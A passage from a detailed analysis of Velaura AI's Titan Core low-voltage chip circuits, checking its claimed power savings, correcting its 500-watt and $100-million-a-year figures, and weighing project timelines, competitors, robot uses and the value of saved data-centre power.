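If arithmetic takes half the power and Titan Core cuts it fourfold, the saving is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent. For a chip that draws 1,000 watts:

| Arithmetic share | Reduction in arithmetic power | Power saved | Power left | Whole-chip performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 times | 200 W | 800 W | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 250 W | 750 W | 1.33 times |
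| 50% | 4 times | 375 W | 625 W | 1.60 times |
| 70% | 2 times | 350 W | 650 W | 1.54 times |
| 70% | 4 times | 525 W | 475 W | 2.11 times |

Going from a twofold to a fourfold reduction saves only half as much power as the first halving. At a 50 percent share, the first halving saves 250 watts and the second saves 125. The second halving is also much harder. In the earlier example of a lower-voltage circuit, halving the switching energy took fewer than two copies of the circuit, and quartering it took about five. A customer might reasonably settle for a twofold reduction.

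Velaura claims up to a twofold reduction in power for the whole chip. By the formula, a twofold reduction would require Titan Core to cut the power used for arithmetic fourfold on a chip where arithmetic took 67 percent of the total, or 3.5-fold where it took 70 percent. This is possible on Velaura's own numbers, but only near the top of both ranges.

A chip's total power use could fall fourfold only if the chip did nothing but arithmetic. Some of the August coverage implied that cut for the whole chip, but SiliconANGLE correctly applied the fourfold figure only to the calculations.

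### Velaura's 500-watt example

In March, Gupta estimated that a 1,000-watt accelerator could save 250 to 500 watts. He assumed that matrix multiplication used about half of its power and that this half could be cut by a factor of two to four. The upper figure should be 375 watts, because cutting 500 watts by a factor of four leaves 125.

On his assumptions, the arithmetic circuits use 500 watts in total. They would have to run on no power at all to save 500.

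Gupta may have doubled 250 watts because four is twice two. Or he may have taken the 500 watts from the claim of "up to" two times for the whole chip, which requires an arithmetic share of 67 percent, and used it in an example with a 50 percent share. The second explanation seems more likely, because GamesBeat reported up to 500 watts alongside the twofold claim at the launch. Gupta also told GamesBeat that the arithmetic share was 50 to 70 percent, while his article gave 40 to 70 percent.

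Velaura AI's product page for Titan Core still listed savings of 250 to 500 watts in October 2026. The page doesn't mention the 50 percent assumption, so the range isn't contradictory in the same way. With shares of 40 to 70 percent and reductions of two to four times, savings could range from 200 to 525 watts. The page's minimum is therefore too high for a customer with a 40 percent share and a twofold reduction, who would save only 200 watts. A customer who mainly generates text for a few users at a time would save much less than that.

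The mistake affects Velaura's estimates of how much money a chip would save, because the higher estimates are based on 500 watts. It isn't evidence that the technology doesn't work.

### A more realistic saving

It seems reasonable to assume that arithmetic uses about 60 percent of a chip's power during training and prompt reading. Halving that, which seemed plausible from the physics, would save about 300 watts on a 1,000-watt chip. If arithmetic uses 15 percent during generation with moderate batches, halving it would save 75 watts. A chip that draws 1,000 watts throughout and divides its time equally between the two jobs would save about 190 watts on average, or 280 if Velaura achieved the fourfold reduction.

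Titan Core keeps some parts of the chip at a different voltage, and the converters between the voltages use power, which reduces the saving further. Any extra error protection outside the arithmetic blocks would also reduce it. If the converters and error protection together took 2 percent of the chip's power, the saving would shrink by 20 watts.

Chips also use energy while idle. Xue and Huang assumed that accelerators work 60 percent of the time and found that idle periods accounted for 17 to 32 percent of their total energy use. Low-voltage arithmetic saves very little during those periods beyond some leakage, so a 19 percent saving while the chip is busy would cut its annual energy use by roughly 13 to 16 percent. Gupta's example assumes that the accelerator runs continuously, so it doesn't account for idle time.

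That would still be a useful saving. Xue and Huang's method of switching off idle components saved 15.5 percent on average in their simulations, with less than 0.5 percent loss of speed. Liu and colleagues' rewritten software cut data movement's share of the energy used in their matrix multiplication from 17.9 to 12.6 percent, without a new chip. Neither method depends on the voltage of the arithmetic circuits, so a customer could combine them with Titan Core. Cutting the power used by everything else would make arithmetic a larger share of what remained.

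### What Velaura has shown publicly

Gupta wrote in March that Velaura had "demonstrated" the two- to fourfold reduction at the same performance. He did not identify the circuit or give its voltage, clock speed or number format. Nor did he say whether the result came from a manufactured chip or a simulation of a finished layout. For the whole chip, he wrote only that the reduction "translates to" an improvement of up to two times, which suggests that Velaura calculated that figure from the circuit-level one and did not measure it.

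His comments to GamesBeat are more consistent with a simulation than with a finished accelerator. He said that Velaura was working with two of the largest cloud companies "on the concept" and was showing that the reduction was possible. A good simulation of a complete layout would be some evidence, since chip designers rely on such simulations before they pay for manufacturing, but Velaura hasn't published one.

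The August release contains no new measurement and omits the twofold figure for the chip. Velaura AI probably hadn't abandoned that claim, because the product page still listed the corresponding power figures in watts two months later.

Quasa's *Velaura AI Raises $110M at a $1B-Plus Valuation* (2026) reviewed the public evidence a week after the announcement and found no identified customer deployment or independently published test. Quasa is a minor outlet and worked from public documents, so it could easily have missed private results. But it sensibly distinguishes a customer's interest from a power saving, since a cloud company may license the cell libraries or commission a preliminary layout and still decide against making the chip.

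Moorhead had made his optimism conditional on independent validation, but nobody appears to have published any by early December 2026. This is not very surprising, since the launch was only nine months earlier and a new accelerator usually takes years to design and manufacture. A test chip with a single matrix circuit could provide evidence sooner.

Any such test should compare circuits made with the same manufacturing process, because a 2-nanometre Titan Core circuit would use less power than an ordinary 5-nanometre one even if Velaura's methods contributed nothing. The ordinary circuit should also run at the lowest voltage at which it reliably reaches the required speed. Otherwise, part of the saving would come from removing a safety margin that the customer could have removed without Velaura.

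The numbers that the testers multiply can also change the result. Liu and colleagues warn that power depends on the values in the tables, and that their model has to be calibrated on data similar to what it will be used for. For example, multiplying a table of zeros switches very few transistors, so it would make almost any circuit look efficient. The test would also have to run past the first few hundred milliseconds, when a B200 can draw about 1,100 watts before it settles at its limit.

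Testers of a complete accelerator would need to report results separately for training, prompt reading and generation, along with the number of users and the length of their conversations. A company that runs chatbots could learn very little about its own electricity use from a 30 percent saving in training, even if that saving were genuine.

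## What Velaura supplies to chip designers and robot makers

Nobody can run such tests until a customer builds an accelerator around Titan Core, which takes a long joint project. Velaura has described little more than the project's input, the customer's RTL, and its output, a finished layout. The steps in between are fairly standard in the chip industry, so most of them can be reconstructed.

### A Titan Core project, step by step

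Suppose a cloud company is designing a 1,000-watt accelerator for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. About half the power goes to 64 identical arithmetic blocks, each a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-and-add circuits.

The customer gives Velaura the RTL for one block, a target clock speed and its priorities. Chip companies guard their RTL closely, and the customer can probably keep the rest of the chip's RTL to itself. It could also do more of the work in-house. According to SiliconANGLE, some customers use the ready-made cell library, while those with more advanced requirements commission custom circuits.

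Velaura then rebuilds the block from its own low-voltage cells. The RTL specifies that the circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total, but engineers can build a multiplier in many ways that differ in speed, size and power. Velaura has to find one fast enough for the clock at the lower voltage. Its engineers place the cells, draw the wires and copy the finished block 64 times, so even a small improvement is worth a lot of effort.

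The blocks also need their own power supply, because the rest of the chip stays at about 0.75 volts. If Velaura halves the blocks' power by running them at 0.53 volts, they still draw about 470 amps. The customer has to bring that current in through the circuit board and the chip's package separately from the main supply, so Titan Core affects the design of both as well as the layout of the arithmetic.

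Signals that go from a low-voltage block to a higher-voltage one must pass through converters called level shifters. Without one, a 0.53-volt signal would not fully switch off some transistors in a 0.75-volt gate, and current would leak through them constantly. Signals going the other way are easier to handle.

The number of these crossings depends on where designers draw the boundary. A single multiply-and-add circuit with two 8-bit inputs and a 24-bit total has 40 signals going in or out. A whole 128-by-128 grid needs about 2,048 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or roughly one crossing for every three circuits, because neighbouring circuits pass numbers to each other inside the grid. Low voltage therefore suits large matrix grids much better than small arithmetic units scattered around a chip.

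Next, engineers check that the new block does the same job as the old one, using software that proves mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit always give the same result. Trying every input is impractical because even one of these circuits has about 1.1 trillion combinations of inputs and running total. The proof assumes that every signal arrives on time, so it can't rule out the timing errors that low voltage makes more likely.

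Other software checks the timing under many combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation. A transistor's threshold voltage rises as it cools, so a near-threshold circuit can be slowest when the chip has just started up and is still cold, whereas older chips at normal voltage were slowest when hot. Engineers also have to check for wear, excessive voltage drops and violations of the factory's layout rules.

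Finally, Velaura delivers the GDS file for the block, and the customer or its design partner fits it into the rest of the chip. According to *Velaura*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Velaura can instead deliver a chiplet, a separate piece of silicon that shares a package with others. The customer then wouldn't have to fit Velaura's layout into its own, but moving numbers between two pieces of silicon takes more energy than moving them within one, which would reduce the energy saving.

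### Why the software can stay the same

An AI program controls an accelerator through instructions, and the RTL determines what each instruction does. If Velaura's block returns the same bits as the original after the same number of clock cycles, the program runs unchanged. Customers don't have to retrain their models because the rounding also stays the same.

This is a big advantage over switching to another company's accelerator, which can require months of rewriting and tuning software. Gupta slightly overstated it when he told GamesBeat, "You don't have to come up with new software." The customer would probably need to change the firmware that manages the chip's power, because that firmware would have a second supply to control. If Velaura added a pipeline stage, the compiler, which schedules the chip's work, might need adjusting too.

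The customer's hardware engineers would notice the change much more than its programmers. Hardware engineers often revise RTL until late in a project, and Velaura would have to rework the layout each time they changed an arithmetic block. The layout also works for only one manufacturing process. According to Sacra, TSMC began high-volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025 and scheduled two newer processes, N2P and A16, for the second half of 2026. A customer that moved to A16 would need a new layout, and Velaura would need libraries for that process.

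A late block can hold up the whole chip. Wheatley (2026), in *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*, puts the cost of designing and building a custom accelerator at hundreds of millions of dollars. A cautious customer might have its own engineers prepare an ordinary version as a fallback, but it would then pay for the same work twice.

### From RTL to volume production

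Velaura has not published a schedule for a Titan Core project. These are rough estimates based on normal practice for large chips at 3 or 2 nanometres:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Test chip with one arithmetic block, if the customer wants one | 9–12 months |
| Layout of the whole accelerator and final checks | 9–12 months |
| Manufacture and packaging of the first samples | 5–6 months |
| Testing the samples | 3–6 months |
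| A corrected version, if the first has serious faults | 6–9 months |
| Increasing production to high volume | 3–6 months |

A project that skips the test chip and needs no correction would take 20 to 30 months. One that includes a test chip and needs a correction would take 35 to 51 months, although some stages could overlap. A customer that handed over finished RTL in August 2026 would have chips in volume production between April 2028 and February 2029 on the shorter schedule. Most customers would surely want a test chip before trusting a new kind of arithmetic circuit, so 2029 or 2030 is more likely.

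SiMa.ai's robot chip, Modalix, provides a partial check on the last stages. SiMa.ai began sampling the chip in January 2025 (*SiMa.ai Begins Sampling of MLSoC Modalix*), and production followed seven months later (*SiMa.ai Next-Gen Platform for Physical AI in Production*, 2025). The first silicon worked without bugs, and the chip uses an older, easier 6-nanometre process. Even so, SiMa.ai expected the module that carries the chip to be broadly available only in the first quarter of 2026, a year or more after the first samples (*Introducing Modalix SoM*).

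Velaura AI promises "Accelerated Time to Market of 2–3 Years" on the Titan Core page. GamesBeat's account of the launch shows that the comparison is with a company that develops its own low-voltage technology from scratch. Velaura can't mean two to three years sooner than an ordinary accelerator, since the whole project takes about that long. An ordinary accelerator would probably be ready first, because it needs no new arithmetic blocks.

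Two to three years is believable compared with that alternative. Velaura spent four years on its libraries and software, over several generations of manufactured chips, and a well-funded team could easily need more than two years to do the same. But few customers would have to start from scratch. *Customizing Foundation IP to Meet Low-Voltage Requirements* (Appleby, Seitzer and Tanveer, 2025) describes a project at Synopsys, one of the largest suppliers of chip-design software and ready-made circuits. A customer needed a networking chip to run reliably at 0.4 volts and couldn't find suitable circuits. Synopsys redesigned its memory cells, which are usually unreliable at 0.5 volts or below, adapted its logic libraries, and built a test chip to check the memory. It met the customer's eight-month deadline.

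The project partly supports Velaura's case, because the customer's search shows how scarce such circuits were in 2025, but it also suggests that an experienced supplier can produce them quickly. The comparison isn't exact, since Appleby and colleagues don't mention fast matrix arithmetic and the customer's own chip had not yet gone to the factory. Velaura's lead over a hyperscaler working with Synopsys may be closer to one year than three, though that is a guess.

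### Talks, contracts and shipped chips

Velaura has described its customers in several ways:

- **March 2026, launch announcement:** "ongoing engagements" with several leading hyperscalers at 3 and 2 nanometres, and discussions about putting Titan Core into their next accelerators.
- **March 2026, Gupta's interview with GamesBeat:** work with two of the top hyperscalers "on the concept". GamesBeat added that both wanted to use it in their mainstream accelerators.
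- **August 2026, funding announcement:** "multiple hyperscaler engagements", in the words of Velaura AI.
- **August 2026, Khemani's interview with Reuters:** talks with three of the four largest cloud companies as potential customers, as The Next Web reported.

The third company may be new, or Gupta may have counted only the two most advanced discussions, since Velaura was already claiming "several" engagements in the same month that Gupta spoke of two. In August, Khemani was still calling the cloud companies potential customers.

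Khemani declined to name the companies, but any three of the four largest cloud providers must include at least two of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all design their own accelerators. These are the customers Velaura needs, but they have enough engineers to evaluate many suppliers at once, so a meeting or a trial takes them little effort.

In a trial, Velaura might lay out one arithmetic block and show the customer simulations of its power and speed. Gupta's phrase "on the concept" best fits this stage. Under a design contract, the customer would pay Velaura to produce circuits for a particular chip and build its schedule around them. The customer could still cancel the chip or replace Velaura's circuits. Sending the design to the factory is a much stronger commitment, since the first samples of a 2-nanometre chip cost tens of millions of dollars. Even then, the customer might find faults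 or decide against volume production.

Velaura has not announced a signed design contract, but it may have one, because cloud companies often require suppliers to keep quiet about unreleased chips. There seems to have been no news of a customer or a product between the August round and early December 2026. Three and a half months is short compared with the schedule above, so the lack of news is only weak evidence against the company. A named customer before 2028 would be a good sign, though measured results from a test chip would be a better one.

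### Other ways to build a low-power accelerator

Velaura's main competitors are probably hyperscalers' own engineers. They know the RTL, can choose the voltage and the logic together, and don't have to share either with a supplier. Google, for example, could spread the cost of new low-voltage cells over several generations of its TPUs. But an in-house team usually lacks data on how such cells behave in millions of finished chips, which Velaura has from mining.

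Many hyperscalers also hire Broadcom or Marvell to turn their RTL into a layout and manage packaging and manufacturing. Broadcom and Marvell therefore already do the part of the process that Velaura wants to improve. Broadcom has long worked with Google on TPUs, and Sacra links it to Jalapeño, OpenAI's processor. If Broadcom included better low-voltage circuits in its normal service, a customer would have little reason to bring in a company of Velaura's size. But Broadcom or Marvell could license Titan Core, which might be the easiest way for Velaura to reach several customers at once.

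The suppliers of design tools are another threat. Synopsys has already built 0.4-volt circuits to order. Cadence, its main rival, sells software that measures how cells behave at different voltages and checks the timing of the finished chip. TSMC supplies standard cell libraries for its processes and has offered versions of its older processes that run at around 0.4 volts for small battery-powered devices. None of these is a ready-made replacement for Titan Core, since the customer still has to design a fast matrix block, but each makes it easier to do without Velaura. TSMC is also an important partner that worked with Velaura on the libraries, so it has less reason than Synopsys to compete directly.

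Some start-ups offer to replace more of a chip's design than Velaura does. Oxmiq licenses OxCore, which Dina describes as a combination of a GPU, a tensor engine for matrix arithmetic and a third engine that coordinates the work. Oxmiq therefore supplies the logic that a Titan Core customer is supposed to have already. It also tries to save energy by keeping calculations close to memory, which reduces data movement, something Titan Core doesn't affect. A chip company could even use both, by licensing OxCore and asking Velaura to rebuild its tensor engine. TYLsemi combines ready-made chiplets with custom ones, which it says cuts development costs by almost half and development time by more than half, Wheatley reported. It would appeal most to companies that can't afford a custom accelerator.

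Velaura's position is narrower than any of these. Its ideal customer already has a good accelerator design, can't get enough electricity, and doesn't want to develop low-voltage circuits itself. Only a few companies fit that description, but they buy enormous numbers of accelerators.

### What lower power gives a robot

Seligman Ventures, the lead investor, stressed a different market, robots and drones. These machines often can't rely on a connection to a data centre, so they carry an AI computer that runs on the same battery as their motors. A more efficient chip helps less when the motors use most of the power.

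The table compares three imaginary machines. One is an AI computer that uses 60 percent of its power for arithmetic. If Titan Core halves that amount, the computer's total power use falls by 30 percent.

| Machine | Battery | Motors and other equipment | AI computer | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 100 Wh | 200 W | 10 W | 28.6 minutes | 29.0 minutes |
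| Humanoid robot | 1,000 Wh | 300 W | 130 W | 2 h 20 min | 2 h 33 min |
| Slow patrol robot | 500 Wh | 40 W | 65 W | 4 h 46 min | 5 h 51 min |

"Robots and drones" is too broad a category for one claim about battery life. The patrol robot gains more than an hour, but the drone gains only 25 seconds because nearly all of its battery goes to staying in the air. Drones might benefit more from the reduced heat, since a smaller heat sink weighs less, or from doing more calculations on the same 10 watts.

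The 30 percent saving is also optimistic for many of the models that robots run. A robot serves only itself, so it can't batch requests from many users as a cloud company does. A model with 4 billion parameters, the size of NVIDIA's new Cosmos 3 Edge model for robots, takes up 2 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in four bits. SiMa.ai's chip can read about 102 gigabytes a second from memory, according to the specifications in the *Modalix MLSoC Product Brief* (2026), so it could generate at most 51 tokens a second. At about 8 billion operations per token, that is 0.4 trillion operations a second, less than 1 percent of the chip's advertised 50 trillion.

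NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers for robots. The coming T3000 has only 42 percent of the peak arithmetic performance of the top T5000, but NVIDIA says it performs similarly on language, vision and robot-control models. The likely reason, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules*, is that the two have the same memory bandwidth. If arithmetic took only 15 percent of the computer's power, the humanoid in the table would gain three minutes instead of 14.

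Titan Core is better suited to processing camera images, which robots do a lot of, because the chip can apply each parameter to many parts of an image. Robot chips are also smaller than data-centre accelerators, which helps with yield. A company could tune the voltage of each one separately, because it doesn't have to keep pace with thousands of other chips. However, a wrong result could make a robot move dangerously, so customers would want strong evidence that low voltage doesn't make errors more common.

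The size of the market is uncertain too. Sacra cites a forecast that annual installations of industrial robots will rise from 541,000 in 2024 to more than 600,000 by 2027. If 600,000 robots a year each carried an AI computer costing $600 to $3,000, sales of those computers would total $360 million to $1.8 billion a year. A supplier of circuit designs would receive only part of that, and many industrial robots plug into the wall. Humanoids, drones and delivery robots would have to add much more demand for this market to rival data centres. SiMa.ai's chief executive, Krishna Rangasayee, told Dotson that physical AI was the gateway to a $50 trillion market, but that figure seems to cover whole industries, not the chips they might buy.

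### Velaura's own robot processor

Khemani's reported plan not to sell chips is hard to reconcile with the company's job adverts. In April 2026, Velaura AI advertised for a system-on-a-chip (SoC) architect to help define a "clean-sheet architecture" for robots and drones (*SoC Architect*, 2026). An SoC combines processors, memory controllers and connections for cameras and other devices on one piece of silicon. The architect would help decide basic questions such as how to divide sensor processing, AI and motor control among the parts of the chip.

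Two months later, Velaura AI's *RTL Lead* (2026) mentioned a "next-generation Physical AI SoC" and a small team that the company was still assembling. The job included turning the architecture into production-quality silicon. Velaura AI's *RTL Designer* (2026) listed work on compute engines, memory, control processors and the links between them, which together form a complete processor rather than just arithmetic blocks like those of Titan Core.

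On 29 June 2026, Velaura AI advertised for a *Platform Software Lead*, whose work would cover the processor's compilers, drivers, firmware and support for ROS2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. The job included helping to define the software's architecture, so most of the software probably didn't exist yet.

Several explanations could reconcile the adverts with Khemani's statement. He may have been talking only about data centres. Velaura could design the robot processor and license it to companies that make and sell the chips, or build a few as demonstrations. It could also have plans to sell chips that it wasn't ready to discuss in August. Licensing fits both best, but the company has published no name, price, date, or performance or power figures for the processor.

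If the architecture was still open in April 2026, writing the RTL would probably take until at least the spring of 2027. Adding the 20 to 30 months from the earlier estimate puts volume production in 2029 or later, though very late 2028 is possible with unusually good luck. A smaller chip on an older process might be somewhat quicker.

The robot processor would also lose Titan Core's most attractive feature, which is that hyperscalers can keep their existing software. A robot maker that switches to a new Velaura processor has to move its programs to a new platform. Velaura could avoid this by licensing Titan Core to companies that already make robot chips, though some of them might hesitate to share their designs with a future competitor.

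### The robot chips Velaura would have to beat

NVIDIA is the usual choice for complex robots, and it lists Boston Dynamics, Amazon Robotics, FANUC and 1X among the companies building on its Thor platform. Alphabet's drone-delivery company Wing already uses the smaller Jetson Orin Nano Super in its drones, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2*.

Axelera became known for Metis, a chip for cameras, robots and drones, and had shipped to 500 customers by February, Dina reported. Sacra also mentions Hailo's Hailo-10H chip, which runs on about 2.5 watts. TOPS in the table stands for trillions of operations per second.

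| Product | Advertised peak performance | Power | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiMa.ai Modalix | 50 TOPS | Under 10 W | Chip in production since August 2025; modules from $349 |
| SiMa.ai's next chip | 1,000 TOPS | Not announced | First half of 2028 |
| Axelera Metis | 15 TOPS per watt | Depends on the product | On sale |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2 | 78 TOPS | 40% below its predecessor at the same performance | First half of 2027 |
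| NVIDIA Jetson T2000 | 400 TOPS (4-bit) | Not announced | First quarter of 2027 |
| NVIDIA Jetson T3000 | 865 TOPS (4-bit) | About 65 W | First quarter of 2027 |
| NVIDIA Jetson T4000 | 1,200 TOPS (4-bit) | Up to 70 W | On sale, about $3,000 |
| NVIDIA Jetson T5000 | 2,070 TOPS (4-bit) | Up to 130 W | On sale |
| Velaura's processor | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The T5000 and Modalix may be about equally efficient at arithmetic, although dividing each product's stated performance by its power gives 16 TOPS per watt for the T5000 and 5 for Modalix. NVIDIA's figures for its T-series modules are for 4-bit numbers and assume that the chip can skip half of them because they are zero. For 8-bit numbers with no skipping, the T5000's figure falls to about 4 TOPS per watt. SiMa.ai's 50 TOPS is probably an 8-bit figure. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA's power figure covers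 a whole module with memory, and SiMa.ai doesn't say whether Modalix stays under 10 watts at its peak speed.

These products are also improving without Velaura's help. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the Orin Nano 2 would use 40 percent less power than its predecessor at the same performance, a larger saving than the 30 percent assumed for Titan Core in the battery example. The Orin Nano 2 should reach customers in the first half of 2027. By the time Velaura's robot processor is ready, it will probably have to beat newer chips that haven't been announced yet.

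## What the saved power is worth and how Velaura is paid

A more efficient chip lets a robot run longer. It also lowers a hyperscaler's electricity bill or, if the hyperscaler can't get more electricity, lets it run more chips on the power it has. The savings on electricity are surprisingly small next to the price of an accelerator. Running more chips could be worth more than ten times as much as those savings, but only while power is scarce and customers pay high prices for computing.

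### A smaller electricity bill

Gupta assumes electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, saving 250 watts continuously for three years is worth $657, and saving 500 watts is worth $1,314. Velaura rounds these figures to $650 and $1,300, which exclude cooling, according to Velaura AI's summary of its website.

To account for cooling, Gupta suggests using a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.5. PUE is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, each watt saved in a chip saves another half watt of cooling and other overhead.

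| Power saved per chip | Electricity over three years | With an overhead ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 190 W (the earlier estimate for mixed work) | $499 | $749 |
| 250 W | $657 | $986 |
| 375 W | $986 | $1,478 |
| 500 W | $1,314 | $1,971 |

Velaura advertises the 500-watt saving, but under Gupta's assumptions a chip could save at most 375 watts. Including overhead, saving 250 to 375 watts would be worth $986 to $1,478. This is close to the "$1,000 to $1,500 per chip" that Gupta gave GamesBeat in March, so he may have used the right wattage there. The same article's figure of about $1,300 excludes cooling and requires the full 500-watt saving.

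An overhead ratio of 1.5 is too high for the customers Velaura most wants. The largest cloud companies report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.2 for their own sites, and at 1.1 the saving falls to between $723 and $1,084. These companies may also pay less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. At the 4 cents that MARA reported, the saving would be 60 percent smaller, but five years of use instead of three would make it two-thirds larger.

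NVIDIA doesn't publish its prices, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that Blackwell chips, which include the B200, would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. Even counting Gupta's overhead, three years of saved electricity would be worth only about 2.5 to 5 percent of that price.

A rental contract shows more fully what computing costs. Axe Compute, a company that finances and runs AI hardware for others, will provide 2,304 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, storage and 4.8 megawatts of power for $260 million over 36 months, according to BriefGlance's *Axe Compute Secures $43M Upfront Payment for $260M AI Cluster Deal*. That comes to about $113,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Running 4.8 megawatts for three years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $12.6 million, or 5 percent of the contract. BriefGlance is a minor outlet and this is one deal, but its figures would have to be badly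 wrong for electricity to be a large part of the total. Using a quarter less electricity would save just over 1 percent of the contract price.

A fairly small increase in manufacturing cost could cancel a saving of this size. If an accelerator costs $10,000 to make, and a larger chip or lower yield adds 7 percent, the extra $700 is more than a 250-watt reduction saves in electricity, not counting cooling.

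### The claim of $100 million a year

Velaura AI's product page advertises "$100M/year" in potential power savings for typical data centres, and a footnote assumes a facility of 100 megawatts or more. A 100-megawatt site running at full power all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. At Gupta's price, its whole electricity bill would be $87.6 million.

The 100 megawatts in the footnote might cover only computing equipment, not cooling. An overhead ratio of 1.5 would then raise the bill to $131.4 million, but Titan Core would still have to cut it by 76 percent.

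The most likely explanation is that someone at Velaura confused a three-year saving with an annual one. In March, Gupta calculated that 100,000 chips would save $65 million to $130 million over three years. At 1,000 watts each, those chips draw 100 megawatts, the size given in the footnote, and the middle of his range is just under $100 million. His figures come to $22 million to $44 million a year excluding cooling and $33 million to $66 million including it.

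The figure could also describe a much larger site, since the footnote sets only a minimum. The site's size depends partly on how much power the servers and networking around each chip use. NVIDIA rates the B300 at up to 1,400 watts, so Axe's contract provides about 50 percent more power than the chips themselves need. If a 1,000-watt chip also needs another 500 watts for this equipment, saving 250 to 375 watts per chip cuts the site's power by 17 to 25 percent. A site would then have to draw about 460 to 680 megawatts to save $100 million a year.

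Operators are building sites that big. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of about 540 megawatts each. Readers are unlikely to take "100+ MW" to mean a site five times that size.

The value of extra computing doesn't explain the advertised figure either. At Axe's price, a megawatt brings in about $18 million a year, so a 100-megawatt site that freed 17 megawatts could earn roughly $300 million a year from them. That is much more than the advertised figure, which the page describes as power savings anyway.

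### More chips on the same power

A site with 100 megawatts available for chips can run 100,000 of them at 1,000 watts each. If Titan Core lowers each chip's power use to 625 watts, the site can run 160,000.

This overstates the gain because every additional chip needs servers and networking too. If those take 500 watts per chip, the original site needed 150 megawatts for all its computing equipment. Each new chip, with its share of servers and networking, would take 1,125 watts, so the same 150 megawatts could run about 133,000 chips, an increase of a third rather than 60 percent.

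| Power saved per chip | Chips the site can run, counting chip power only | Chips the site can run, counting servers and networking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 190 W | 123,000 | 115,000 |
| 250 W | 133,000 | 120,000 |
| 375 W | 160,000 | 133,000 |

The operator also has to pay for the extra chips. In the 250-watt case, the 20,000 extra chips cost $1 billion, at an assumed $50,000 each including servers and networking. Renting them out at Axe's price would bring in about $2.3 billion over three years, which leaves $1.3 billion for buildings, storage, staff, interest and profit. The electricity bill stays the same because the site uses all its power either way. If the operator instead kept its 100,000 chips and left the freed power unused, it would save $99 million, even with Gupta's generous allowance for cooling.

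So Gupta has a good case that the extra capacity is "often much more valuable than the energy savings themselves". But the $1.3 billion depends heavily on rental prices. If they halved, the same chips would bring in $1.13 billion and leave $130 million, which might not cover the other costs. Customers might also pay less for a hyperscaler's own chip than for a B300.

An operator that hasn't built its site yet could make it smaller instead. Data centres cost very roughly $10 million per megawatt to build, or $10 per watt, excluding the computing equipment. A 250-watt reduction would therefore save about $2,500 per chip, nearly four times the value of the electricity. Gupta mentions lower spending on power delivery and cooling as a benefit but doesn't put a number on it.

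### How scarce electricity is

In its *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. In April, the agency projected 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

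Gupta quotes an older IEA projection of 945 terawatt-hours and calls it AI-related demand, but the figure covers all data centres, including those that store email and run ordinary websites. AI-focused data centres are growing much faster than the rest. Their electricity use rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

A data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or new substation takes roughly twice as long, according to the November outlook cited in *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). A company that started both today could therefore have a finished building without full power for two or three years. In several large markets, the announced data centres would need more power than the entire local system supplies at its peak. The IEA says developers won't build all of them, but it still expects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre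 capacity by the end of the decade.

Some American developers plan to avoid the wait by generating electricity from gas on site. In his statement for Titan Core's launch, Patel expected half of data centres to go "behind-the-meter", meaning they get power without using the public grid, by 2027. The IEA is more cautious, estimating that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030. It found that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

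An efficient chip is worth more when a data centre generates its own power. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30 to 70 percent more gas capacity than the data centre needs, because the supply must be reliable and the load keeps changing. For each megawatt of demand that Titan Core removed, developers would therefore avoid installing 1.3 to 1.7 megawatts of gas generators, when gas turbines are in short supply.

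A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many accelerators operators can add with the power they save. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. That shortage may well be over before Titan Core matters, since the first chips to use it probably won't reach volume production until 2029 or 2030.

Power will probably still be scarce in many places by then, because lines and substations take so long to build. The bigger risk to Velaura is that demand for AI computing disappoints. The IEA warns that data-centre growth depends on what investors expect to earn from it, and the fall in chip shares this autumn suggests that some have become less confident. If companies cancelled many of their planned sites, it would be easier to get electricity for the rest, and Titan Core's value would fall towards what it saves on the electricity bill.

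### Why total electricity use may not fall

Suppose AI accelerators use 400 of the 1,000 terawatt-hours that data centres use in 2030, a quarter of them contain Titan Core, and each of those uses 19 percent less electricity. All three numbers are assumptions, and a quarter is very generous for a product that may only just be reaching the market. The saving would be 19 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2 percent of data centres' use. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so the saving would be less than a thousandth of that. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that the United States alone will add more than 420 terawatt-hours of annual use over five years.

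Operators get even this small saving only if they leave the freed power unused. An operator short of electricity will install more chips instead, so its site will do more calculations for the same electricity bill.

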